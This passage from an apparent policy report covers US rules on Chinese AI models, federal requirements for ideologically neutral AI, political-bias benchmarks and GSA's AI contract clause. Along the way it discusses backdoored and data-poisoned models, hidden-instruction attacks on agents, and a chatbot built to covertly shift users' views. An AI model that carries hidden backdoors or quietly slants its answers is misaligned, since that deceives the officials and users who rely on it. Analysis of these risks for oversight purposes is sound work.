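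A user who hosts the model can also scan the weights and decide when to change versions, while someone who uses DeepSeek's app can do neither and faces all four risks.

### Existing bans

The first American bans mostly targeted DeepSeek's app. In January and February 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state government devices. The Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also told staff not to use it. These measures work well against the most immediate risk, which was to data, but banning an app from phones has little effect on a contractor who runs the model's weights on a server.

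Congress set stricter rules for the Pentagon in Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. The section requires the Pentagon to remove from its systems any AI made by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek. It also bars contractors from using that AI in their Pentagon work, and allows waivers for purposes such as research. The ban covers DeepSeek's model weights as well as its app.

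The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would extend the idea to the whole executive branch. A federal council would list AI developed by companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and agencies could not buy or use anything on the list without an exemption. A company could have its AI removed from the list by proving that no foreign adversary controls the company. Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, sponsored the bill in the House. In November 2026 he was still recommending that the government bar Chinese models from federal systems, so the bill has evidently not achieved its purpose. Agencies can also restrict foreign models through their contracts.

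No federal law generally prevents a private company from running a downloaded Chinese model. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to the company but not whether they may use its free software.

### Should the bans go further?

Opponents of a wider ban point out that anyone can inspect and retrain an open-weight model. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. Researchers derived a second model from it that did not have this slant and said the evidence showed that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

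A Chinese model's biases sometimes survive in models derived from it. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers and found that its biases were often more extreme than R1's own. Retraining can correct the answers that developers think to check, but it gives no assurance about behaviour they never tested, such as whether the model writes secure code for a Tibetan bank. Inspecting the model also gives limited assurance, because current scanners find only simple backdoors. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) distinguishes fully open-source models, whose developers publish the training data and code, from those with only the weights available. Most Chinese models described as open are of the second kind, so outsiders can't check their training data for poisoning.

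Cost is a stronger argument, and the chairmen largely accept it. They found that the best American open-weight model placed tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese ones, and that American developers don't offer the combination of price and performance that customers want. A small company forced to switch could end up paying more for a worse model, or sending its customers' data to an outside supplier instead of keeping it on its own machines. Federal agencies have much less reason to complain, because the saving from a free model is small compared with the damage from a compromised intelligence system.

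The evidence of planted backdoors is also very thin. None of the CAISI evaluations described here reports one, and CrowdStrike thinks what it found was probably accidental. The best-documented tampering with a Chinese model was done by Pliny the Liberator, who had no connection with the Chinese state. An open-weight model is a risky place for a state to hide a backdoor, because thousands of foreign researchers keep permanent copies and may find it years later with better tools. Discovery would badly damage the exports Beijing is promoting.

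Supporters of a ban reply that today's tests would probably miss a well-made backdoor. The chairmen write that the models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", and their report has a classified annex, which may contain more. But the tests are also weak for American models. The case for a ban therefore rests on the Chinese government's power to compel its companies to cooperate and its motive to harm American security, rather than on anything researchers have found in the weights.

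The possibility of a backdoor is reason enough to exclude Chinese models from federal systems that handle intelligence, weapons or sensitive code. Agencies could not rule out a backdoor before relying on a model, and they lose little by excluding Chinese ones because they have others to choose from. The case for exclusion is much weaker for a company that uses Qwen to summarise complaints about holiday rentals, because a backdoor would gain Beijing little and the company can check the summaries. Electric utilities and banks fall between these cases, and the chairmen's proposal to bar the models only from high-risk functions is sensible for them.

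The think tank CNAS (2026) proposes less drastic measures. It wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, CISA to issue security alerts about these systems, and the government to set testing standards for cloud companies that host them. This would help private users, who are not bound by a federal ban. But CAISI has a small budget and is unlikely to meet a three-day deadline without giving up most of the tests that make its reports useful. Its report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release, and its assessment of Kimi K3 took seven days and covered only cyber capabilities. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House, urged the Commerce Department to appoint a leader for CAISI because Chinese models were advancing so quickly.

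A ban on Chinese models in contract work would face a more basic problem, because contractors don't always know what their tools contain. They could comply only if companies like Anysphere disclosed which model they started from. The provenance standard and the bill of materials should therefore come first. Both would be useful even if Congress never passed a ban, since a buyer who knows that a coding tool has a Chinese base model can at least test it on the prompts that made R1 write worse code.

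## The federal rules against ideological bias in AI

American models also have political slants, and since December 2025 agencies have had to address them in every new contract for a language model. The rules grew out of a complaint about diversity programmes rather than foreign manipulation. They are still relevant to integrity because they require suppliers to give the government some information about how they shaped a model's answers.

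### From the executive order to the OMB memorandum

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It allows agencies to buy only language models developed in accordance with two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
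- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its output unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

The last condition makes the second principle much less strict than it first appears, because a developer can keep a slant in its model by disclosing it.

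Trump's stated reason for the order was accuracy. He gave three examples: a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures, one that would celebrate the achievements of other races but not those of white people, and one that said a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. None of these examples involves an adversary, and the order does not describe ideological bias as a security threat.

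On 11 December 2025, OMB issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, known as memorandum M-26-04, which tells agencies how to carry out the order. The memorandum repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies must now ask anyone offering a language model for at least four things, most of which large developers already publish: an acceptable use policy; a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores; guidance for users; and a way to report answers that violate the principles.

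An agency that wants more assurance may also ask about the model's standing instructions, its content filters, the results of bias tests, and any changes a reseller made. The optional questions that would help most against hostile influence are whether any training took place abroad, and where, and whether the developer changed the model to satisfy a government other than the federal one. An agency could have learned from honest answers that Cursor's Composer 2 had a Chinese base model. But the mandatory rules don't cover models that an agency downloads under a free open-source licence. OMB only recommends "due diligence" for those, so the Chinese models whose slant researchers have documented best can enter an agency without any of these disclosures.

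Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give their staff a way to report biased answers. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

National security systems, such as those used for intelligence and weapons, are exempt, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. The Pentagon went further in a strategy memorandum of 9 January, in which the Department of War (2026) barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days. Dalton, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, called that deadline unrealistic for such a difficult problem. The memorandum also calls for new models to be in use within 30 days of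 public release, which leaves little time to test them for slant. In October the Pentagon gave its buyers templates and standard contract wording for the two principles, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). GSA has also issued AI terms for its new contracts, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). NSPM-11 also includes language on bias.

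### How the Energy Department applied the rules

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), an acquisition letter dated 8 May, came out about eight weeks after OMB's deadline. It contains a clause for contracts in which AI is a predominant part of the purchase.

Trump's executive order forbids developers to build in a slant intentionally. The department's clause is stricter on this point, requiring that a model's default answers not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", whether or not anyone intended them to. A contractor could therefore be in breach because of a slant that came from web text or that a foreign government planted.

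Contractors must test the model for bias, for example by giving it matching requests from opposing political sides, and must reverify compliance every year. If the department finds a systematic slant, the contractor must correct it at no extra cost. If the contractor fails to do so, the department can withhold payment, stop using particular functions or end the contract. The contractor must also give advance notice of important changes to the model, its training data or its filters. This notice requirement may be the most useful term for security when an agency rents its model.

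But the clause sets no passing score. It describes the test questions as "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", so it's unclear who should write them. The word "viewpoint" is also too broad. A model that gives the correct age of the earth disadvantages the viewpoint that it is 6,000 years old. If the department reads the clause literally, a contractor can't satisfy both principles on that question.

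The letter doesn't yet apply to management and operating contracts, under which companies and universities run the national laboratories, so some of the department's most sensitive scientific work isn't covered. The department says applying the policy to research is complicated and promises further guidance.

### How researchers measure political slant

Early studies mostly gave models questionnaires such as the Political Compass, which asks whether the respondent agrees with a series of statements. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that larger models still tend to land in the left-libertarian quadrant. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) cautions that a forced choice makes a balanced answer impossible. The model in that study gave balanced answers to all 84 prompts when it could write freely. A questionnaire may thus show which option a model picks when it has to choose one, but not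 how it would brief an official.

The developers now prefer open-ended questions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 (best) to 1. The worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and GPT-5 scored about 30 per cent lower than its predecessors. Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

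OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's actual answers showed signs of political bias. Most of ChatGPT's answers have nothing to do with politics, so the figure would be a poor guide for an agency whose analysts routinely ask about foreign governments.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. One prompt in a pair might ask for an essay supporting the Democrats' health policy, and the other for one supporting the Republicans'. A grading model checks whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge the other side, and whether the model refuses to answer. The scores for equal helpfulness were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

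The small differences between the top models mean little. Anthropic ran its own models with standing instructions that asked for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no standing instructions. The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it agreed with GPT-5's grades on 92 per cent of individual pairs, more than the 85 per cent agreement between human raters. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

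*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test for subtler differences. Researchers from the Center for AI Safety and UC Berkeley chose 50 pairs of subjects with similar roles on the left and right, such as Obama and Reagan, and asked models to praise and criticise both. One score measures whether the tone and framing match, and another measures whether the answers are directly helpful. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of harms done by Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam, criticising particular laws and movements instead.

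Phan and colleagues also ran Anthropic's test on the same models, so it is possible to compare the measures:

| Model | Equal help (Anthropic's test) | Matching tone (Phan and colleagues) | Helpfulness (Phan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

GPT-5.5 looks almost neutral in the first column and badly slanted in the second. But the first two columns rank the four models in the same order, and Phan and colleagues found that their ranking held when they changed the grading model. An agency can therefore use such tests to compare products, but a score of 90 per cent does not prove that a model is neutral.

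The results also weaken the case for relying on user complaints. A user who asks for a criticism of Islam gets an answer that may be defensible on its own, and could notice the slant only by comparing that answer with the harsher one about Christianity.

### Choosing the neutral point

Each of these tests depends on a decision about what a neutral answer would be. OpenAI wrote reference answers that followed its own rules for its models, and even those did not score zero for bias, which suggests that the grading was strict.

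Another approach is to take the midpoint between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer. Suppose raters place answers on a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). If the samples are at L and R, the neutral point is

m = (L + R)/2.

With samples at −6 and +6, m is 0, and an answer at 0 counts as balanced. If the evaluator instead picks a milder right-leaning sample, at +2, m is −2, and the same answer appears to lean right by two points.

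Phan and colleagues used a midpoint of this kind to train a small Qwen model to be more consistent, with sample answers written by Gemini. They acknowledge that the trained model would inherit any imbalance in the samples, and that the midpoint on an issue may not be what most people believe. Training on only about 1,000 prompts raised the model's score for matching tone from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent. They also cite earlier work by Rozado in which light fine-tuning moved models to arbitrary positions on the political spectrum, so someone with access to a model could add a slant about as easily as remove one.

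Anthropic's test does not rely on a midpoint because it checks only whether both requests are treated equally, but this assumes that equal treatment is warranted. Where the evidence strongly favours one side, equally persuasive essays may be fair to users and still leave them misinformed.

The choice of topics matters more for national security than any of this. Both Anthropic's test and the one by Phan and colleagues concentrate on American or Western politics, so an agency cannot infer from DeepSeek V4 Pro's 82 per cent how the model would describe Taiwan. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which applies Anthropic's grading rules, finds that a model's neutrality also varies with the language of the prompt, much as Chinese state narratives appear more often in answers written in Chinese. An agency could therefore buy a model that treats Democrats and Republicans identically but repeats a foreign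 government's version of events.

### Is ideological bias a security problem?

The Pentagon's January memorandum treats ideological tuning as a defect in a military tool, but it doesn't spell out the argument. The argument needs three premises:

1. Officials rely on AI models for work that affects national security.
2. A slanted model shifts their judgments.
3. The shifted judgments harm security.

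The first claim is true, with some qualification. Pentagon staff use commercial models widely, and the military uses Maven to help choose targets, but civilian agencies labeled only about an eighth of their AI uses in 2025 as high-impact.

There is now good experimental evidence on the second premise, though it comes from the general public. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 registered voters used a purpose-built chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations,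 or 21 points.

The hidden slant had so little effect partly because basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the users in that group never saw a mention. But even among users who did see one, views shifted by only about 0.07 standard deviations.

A government analyst who covers Iran is in a different position, because they ask about Iran every day. In a smaller test that comes closer to this, the same team paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to be positive about social media or to give a balanced account. The positive version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. This result is probably a better guide to the effect of a slanted model in an office than either of the headline results, but it still measures only opinion.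 If a model leaves half the missiles out of a summary, an analyst may draw the wrong conclusion even though their opinions haven't changed.

Opinions are also an unreliable guide to what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in which chatbots persuaded participants to sign real petitions and give money to charity. The chatbots' effects on attitudes did not correlate with their effects on behaviour. Researchers should run a similar experiment that gives analysts slanted and unslanted summaries of the same reports and compares their assessments. This would be a cheap and direct test of the premise.

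Whether the third premise holds depends on the subject. It's hard to see how a model's slant on abortion would affect a missile estimate, but a slant about who is dangerous could affect how an agency sorts threat reports. Phan and colleagues cite a study by Huff and Lucas in which models were more likely to call an incident terrorism if the perpetrator was Muslim or right-wing than if Christian or left-wing. An agency that used such a model to sort reports would overlook some threats and exaggerate others.

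A shared model makes this worse, because its slant doesn't average out. Suppose each analyst's estimate has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, and the model pushes every estimate in the same direction by b. The typical error of the average of n estimates is then

√(b² + σ²/n).

If σ is 10 and the model adds no slant, 25 analysts together have a typical error of 2. If the model adds a slant of 3, their error rises to about 3.6, and it never falls below 3 however many analysts the agency hires. Human analysts with different prejudices partly correct one another, but they can't if they all start from the same summary.

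The argument therefore works for tasks in which a slant affects a security judgment, such as assessing threats or foreign governments, but it doesn't justify treating every partisan slant as a security matter. It also fits the existing rules poorly, because OMB exempts the systems where the danger is greatest and the published tests mostly concern domestic politics.

### Objections and the administration's reply

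The most basic objection is that nobody can define neutrality. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias. In *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order*, law professor Rozenshtein (2025) sensibly distinguishes "strong" neutrality, the absence of any viewpoint, which no model can achieve, from "weak" neutrality, which only requires a model not to take firm, unrequested positions on contested issues without making that clear to the user. Agencies can reasonably ask for weak neutrality.

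Even then, the two principles may conflict. Phan and colleagues cite research by Fulay and colleagues in which training models to be truthful made them lean left. If that holds for current models, a developer who tries to meet the first principle could violate the second, at least as the Energy Department words it.

Critics also fear that the government will impose its own slant. The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) argues that the order would in practice make companies conform to the administration's ideology. There is evidence for this worry. DEI is the only dogma that the order names. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump denounced "woke Marxist lunacy" when he signed it. Rozenshtein notes that the order does not mention Grok, which had recently been calling itself "MechaHitler".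 According to Brookings, the administration also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI risk framework. Brookings considers the policy censorship and a violation of the First Amendment.

Rozenshtein thinks the order is probably constitutional. In *Rust v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court let the government fund family planning services on condition that providers did not discuss abortion as part of those services, because the government may decide what its own programmes pay for. However, it may not use a contract to control what a company says elsewhere. A developer could object that it can't afford to maintain separate models for the government and the public, so a federal standard would also change the public's model. Rozenshtein replies that the order covers only intentional choices, which developers can vary between customers through fine-tuning,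 and that vendors can comply by disclosing those choices.

The administration relies on much the same points. Trump's order states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" private AI but must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. It tells OMB to allow for technical limits, let vendors take different approaches, and accept disclosure of system prompts, specifications or test results as evidence of openness. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out that OMB's memorandum bans no particular model. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* found that the memorandum reads more like guidance for high-risk contracts than a political document. However, David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had said the order was mainly aimed at DEI.

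This is a good answer to the free speech objection as long as agencies require only disclosure. The Energy Department's clause also covers unintended slant and demands neutral answers, so a vendor can disclose everything and still lose its payment. Contractors that resell other companies' models have the strongest complaint. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns* that an industry coalition, commenting on GSA's draft terms, wrote that such contractors cannot "guarantee model neutrality". Agencies could address much of this objection, and the fear of political enforcement, by publishing their test questions and pass marks before they ask for bids.

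Disclosure may also help users protect themselves. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which ChatGPT argued for the consensus among economists on subjects where participants disagreed with that consensus. Participants were harder to persuade if they had first read a warning that the model was biased against their party. But because the model had instructions to be truthful, the warning also made them less willing to accept sound information.

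The main security weakness of disclosure is that a supplier can reveal only what it knows. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the model's standing instructions. An agency could not have learned of the problem from documents supplied with a contract, but it would probably have noticed within a day if it had asked the model the same few dozen questions every morning.

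## Government data inside commercial models

An agency that questions a commercial model every morning reveals some information to the supplier each time, and its staff reveal far more in their ordinary work. Since 19 October 2026, a standard GSA contract clause, 552.239-7001, has limited what suppliers may do with this information. The clause mostly concerns confidentiality, but keeping the supplier's records secret also helps protect integrity, because an attacker may be able to learn from them which documents an agency's assistant reads and which tools it can use.

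GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its buying rules that serves as agency policy before formal rulemaking. According to Will, contracting officers could use the clause from the end of September and may add it to existing contracts. The deviation lasts until GSA withdraws it or adopts a formal rule. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that GSA designed the clause for government-wide contracts, including the Federal Supply Schedule.

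GSA updates the Schedule in numbered "refreshes" and originally planned to add the clause in Refresh 31. Industry objections delayed it, and Federal Schedules' *GSA MAS Refresh 32* (2026) reports that the June refresh also omitted it. GSA then scheduled it for Refresh 34 on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It is unclear whether that refresh took place on time, so an older Schedule contract may not contain the clause.

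### When the clause applies

Suppose a workplace safety agency plans surprise inspections of 40 warehouses next month, and an official pastes the unpublished plan into a chatbot to get a travel schedule. If the agency's contract for the chatbot includes the clause, the clause protects the plan. It covers chatbots, agents, document tools and similar products that have a language model as a material feature and take in or produce government data. It also overrides any conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts with a click.

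If the official uses a free personal account, there is no such contract and the supplier's ordinary terms apply. The clause also doesn't cover AI that contractors use only internally, so the plan normally loses its protection if the agency emails it to a consultant who pastes it into their own chatbot. Contracting officers can extend the clause to such tools, and should whenever a contractor will handle plans like this one.

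GSA left this gap when it narrowed the clause. The first draft applied to any AI that a contractor supplied or used in performing a GSA contract. The law firm Jenner & Block points out that this could have covered almost any tool. The June draft applied when a language model processed government data. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that "processed by" was ambiguous. Whether a model is a "material feature" will also sometimes be debatable, but a chatbot is plainly covered.

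### What the supplier may do with the plan

The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), divides government data into inputs and outputs. The inspection plan and the official's request are inputs. The travel schedule is an output, and so are logs, metadata and anything else derived from the exchange. The government owns all of this data. The final clause clarifies that outputs don't include the supplier's own earlier material or other companies' proprietary data, so the agency gains no rights over a map database that the chatbot used for the schedule.

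The first draft forbade suppliers to use government data to train, fine-tune or improve any model, except one developed specifically for the government. It also barred them from using the data for marketing, strategy or other business decisions. The June draft kept these restrictions and extended them to every party in the delivery chain, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). Will's account of the final changes mentions no relaxation of the training ban. It quotes the final clause as giving hosting and support companies access to government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. The supplier is therefore almost certainly still barred from training its public model on the inspection plan.

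Keeping government data out of training is much easier than removing it afterwards, because whatever a model learns from a file is spread across its weights and remains after the supplier deletes the file. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that when the contract ends, the supplier must delete the government's data along with the "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches" made from it, and document the deletion. This works for a model tuned for one agency, because the supplier can delete the whole model, but no supplier would delete a model that all its customers use.

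An agency has little chance of catching a supplier that breaks the training ban. It could put an invented phrase in its documents and later check whether the supplier's public model can complete it. But models rarely memorise text that appears only once in their training data. The Russian "biolabs" story that Llama reproduced had appeared in a web archive at least 17 times. If the model completed the phrase, that would be strong evidence of a violation, but a failure would be only weak evidence that the supplier had complied.

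### What usage records reveal

Even a supplier that never trains on the plan can learn from how the agency uses its product. In *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition* (Tillipman, 2026), a law professor calls the traces of this use "data dust". They include tasks that users abandon, requests that the model refuses and sudden rises in activity.

The drafts did not count technical data, such as token counts and processing times, as government data unless it contained "government usage context", which they did not define. At a GSA listening session in July, Tillipman proposed a test with three questions. Does the record exist because the government used the system under the contract? Does it reveal how the government works? If no single record does, do the records together support a material inference about the government's nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities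 or methods? The final clause adopts a definition very close to this test.

Token counts show why the records need to be judged together. Suppose that 400 federal offices each use an average of 200,000 tokens a day, with a standard deviation of 30,000, and that preparing the inspections raises one office's use to 500,000. In that office's own records, the rise is

(500,000 − 200,000)/30,000 = 10 standard deviations,

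which anyone would notice. If the offices' use varies independently, the standard deviation of the government-wide total is 30,000 × √400 = 600,000. The same rise is then only half a standard deviation and disappears among ordinary fluctuations. A warehouse company that obtained the office's figures might guess that inspections were coming, but the total would tell it nothing.

Tillipman had asked GSA to decide whether the test applies to the ordering agency or to the government as a whole. The final definition refers only to "the Government", so a supplier could choose the more convenient reading. The supplier also decides first which records count, inside its own systems. The June draft did not require it to record that decision, so an agency might never learn that a dispute was possible.

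It is harder to say what a supplier may do with a general lesson. For example, the agency might pay the supplier to find out why inspectors abandon the scheduling tool, and the supplier's engineers might discover that people give up when a form has too many fields. The engineers may fix the agency's version, but Tillipman found no rule in the June draft on whether they may also shorten the forms they sell to everyone else. She suggests borrowing from the rules on conflicts of interest. If the same staff work on government support and commercial products, the agency could infer misuse, and the supplier could respond with dated records showing that it had the idea independently. The proposal is workable, though large suppliers can separate their teams more easily than small ones.

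### Notice, tests and suspension

The supplier must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, for example if someone at the company used the inspection plan to train its public model. The supplier has seven days to report a material change that makes the model more biased, less truthful or less capable, or that weakens its safety limits. The notice must explain the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it and what harm the supplier found.

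Both duties depend on what the supplier notices. Zava points out that the seven-day notice period starts when the supplier identifies the change. If the supplier takes three weeks to identify a fault, the agency may not hear of it until four weeks after it appeared. The agency will get no notice of a backdoor that nobody at the supplier knows about.

The right to test is therefore more valuable. The government may run its own automated tests on the model in the form its staff use, which would let an agency ask the same questions every morning and compare the answers. The supplier must make best efforts to provide the tools for this. The first draft also treated the government's test questions as government data, which would have prevented the supplier from training on them. *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) objected that the government did not have to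 disclose its methods for judging bias. An agency can meet this objection by publishing its methods, pass marks and some sample questions while keeping the real questions secret.

These tests still rely only on prompts and answers, which reveal few hidden behaviours. The first draft gave the government no right to examine the weights. An agency that wants its supplier to scan a model for backdoors must negotiate that separately.

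When a supplier replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the agency test the new one alongside the old for at least 30 days if it is a major version, or 15 days if it is a minor one. This would give the agency time to repeat its checks before anyone relies on the new model. The protection is weaker if the supplier resells another company's model. The supplier must then pass on the developer's retirement notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. The notice may still be long, as when Anthropic gave developers 61 days' warning before retiring one of its Claude Sonnet models on 30 November.

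For agents, the supplier must also provide a summary of recorded steps, including which sources the agent retrieved. After a suspected hidden-instruction attack, investigators could use the summary to find the document that carried the instructions. The clause states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", and it covers only steps that the system records.

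The government may suspend use of a model at any time. Under the June draft, a suspension would have lasted only until the supplier had satisfactorily addressed the performance problem. If an agency ends the contract for cause, the supplier is liable for the cost of removing the model, up to 25 per cent of the affected order. If removing a model from a $2 million order costs $800,000, the supplier pays $500,000 and the agency pays $300,000.

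### Subcontractors, open models and foreign control

A prime contractor, the company that holds the contract with the government, often relies on others to develop or host the model. It must pass the clause's terms on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate a model that processes government data, a requirement called flow-down. The prime contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must make best efforts to vet these subcontractors.

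The June draft set separate terms for developers, operators, integrators and service providers (Holland & Knight, 2026). Nvidia objected that the draft burdened developers of open models who might never see government data, and that they would be shut out of federal work because they couldn't comply. Palantir, which provides a platform for other companies' models, also objected, calling it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control. Will reports that Nvidia also cited a letter from more than 230 companies defending open-weight models.

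GSA mostly accepted Nvidia's argument. Under the final clause, a subcontractor is a company that handles government data in connection with the contract. If a contractor downloads a model and runs it on its own server, the developer never receives the inspection plan and has no duties under the clause. Palantir got less of what it wanted because the prime contractor is still responsible.

The treatment of foreign models has also changed. The first draft allowed only American AI and banned any component that a foreign entity had developed or controlled. By June, GSA had moved towards screening foreign ownership according to risk, which the contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed. The final clause distinguishes three kinds of openness:

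- A **fully open model** comes with its architecture, weights, code and datasets available for inspection.
- An **open-weight model** comes with its weights but not the corresponding training code and data.
- An **open-LLM component** is open-source software that forms part of a language model system.

Prime contractors don't have to pass the requirements on origin, ownership and foreign control down to fully open models or open-source components. Open-weight models, which include most Chinese models described as open, are not exempt. The distinction makes some sense for security because fully open models publish their training data, but this helps only if someone searches the data for poisoned documents, and a search could easily miss 250 of them among billions.

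It isn't clear what the missing exemption means in practice. If Alibaba, for example, never handled government data, it would not be a subcontractor, and the contractor would have nobody to pass the requirements to. GSA should use the formal rulemaking to say whether a contractor may use the model at all in that case. Agencies also need to know early which models they are getting. Unless the contract set another date, the June draft gave suppliers up to 120 days after starting work to disclose the models they used, according to the law firm Venable (2026). An agency could therefore have relied on a model for four months without knowing which one it was.

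### What GSA changed and who asked for it

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. The main terms developed as follows:

| Term | First draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that contractors supply or use | Models that process government data | AI that the government buys |
| Government usage context | Undefined | Undefined | Defined |
| Breaches to report within 72 hours | Security incidents only | Any known breach of the clause | Material violations |
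| Flow-down | Contractor answers for every provider | Duties by role | Duties for those who handle government data |
| Political neutrality | Both "unbiased AI principles", naming diversity, equity and inclusion | Principles kept, without those words | Mostly replaced by "reasonable efforts" at factual answers |

Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft dropped the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. That draft still barred suppliers from embedding "partisan or ideological judgments", but the final clause does not. The final clause still requires suppliers to make reasonable efforts to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, which is close to the truth-seeking principle.

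Industry and civil liberties groups had both objected to the principles. The software industry group BSA considered them infeasible. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy and Technology and two other groups called them a key concern in a joint letter. The headline of Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, comes from Tillipman's reaction to the change.

The change is smaller than that reaction suggests. The government can still ask for documents and test methods related to the principles, and can test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant and worried that it could become a pretext for rejecting a supplier. Agencies must also still follow OMB memorandum M-26-04, so the principles will probably reappear in individual orders.

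The remaining duty is the more useful one for security because it could cover bias caused by text planted on the web, no matter who planted it. The first draft's requirement of truthful, objective answers could have covered this too, so the final wording is no improvement on this point. "Reasonable efforts" is also vague, and Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that officials could still use it to pressure suppliers, though less easily than before.

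The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, sees many improvements in the clause but thinks parts of it could still keep technology companies out of government work. Palantir had argued in August that GSA has no independent authority to make a government-wide rule, and asked it to withdraw the proposal. Tillipman objects to governing AI mainly through contracts, which lack the accountability, deliberation and permanence of legislation. The clause lacks permanence, for example, because it is a deviation that GSA can withdraw without asking Congress.

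### The Justice Department's data rule

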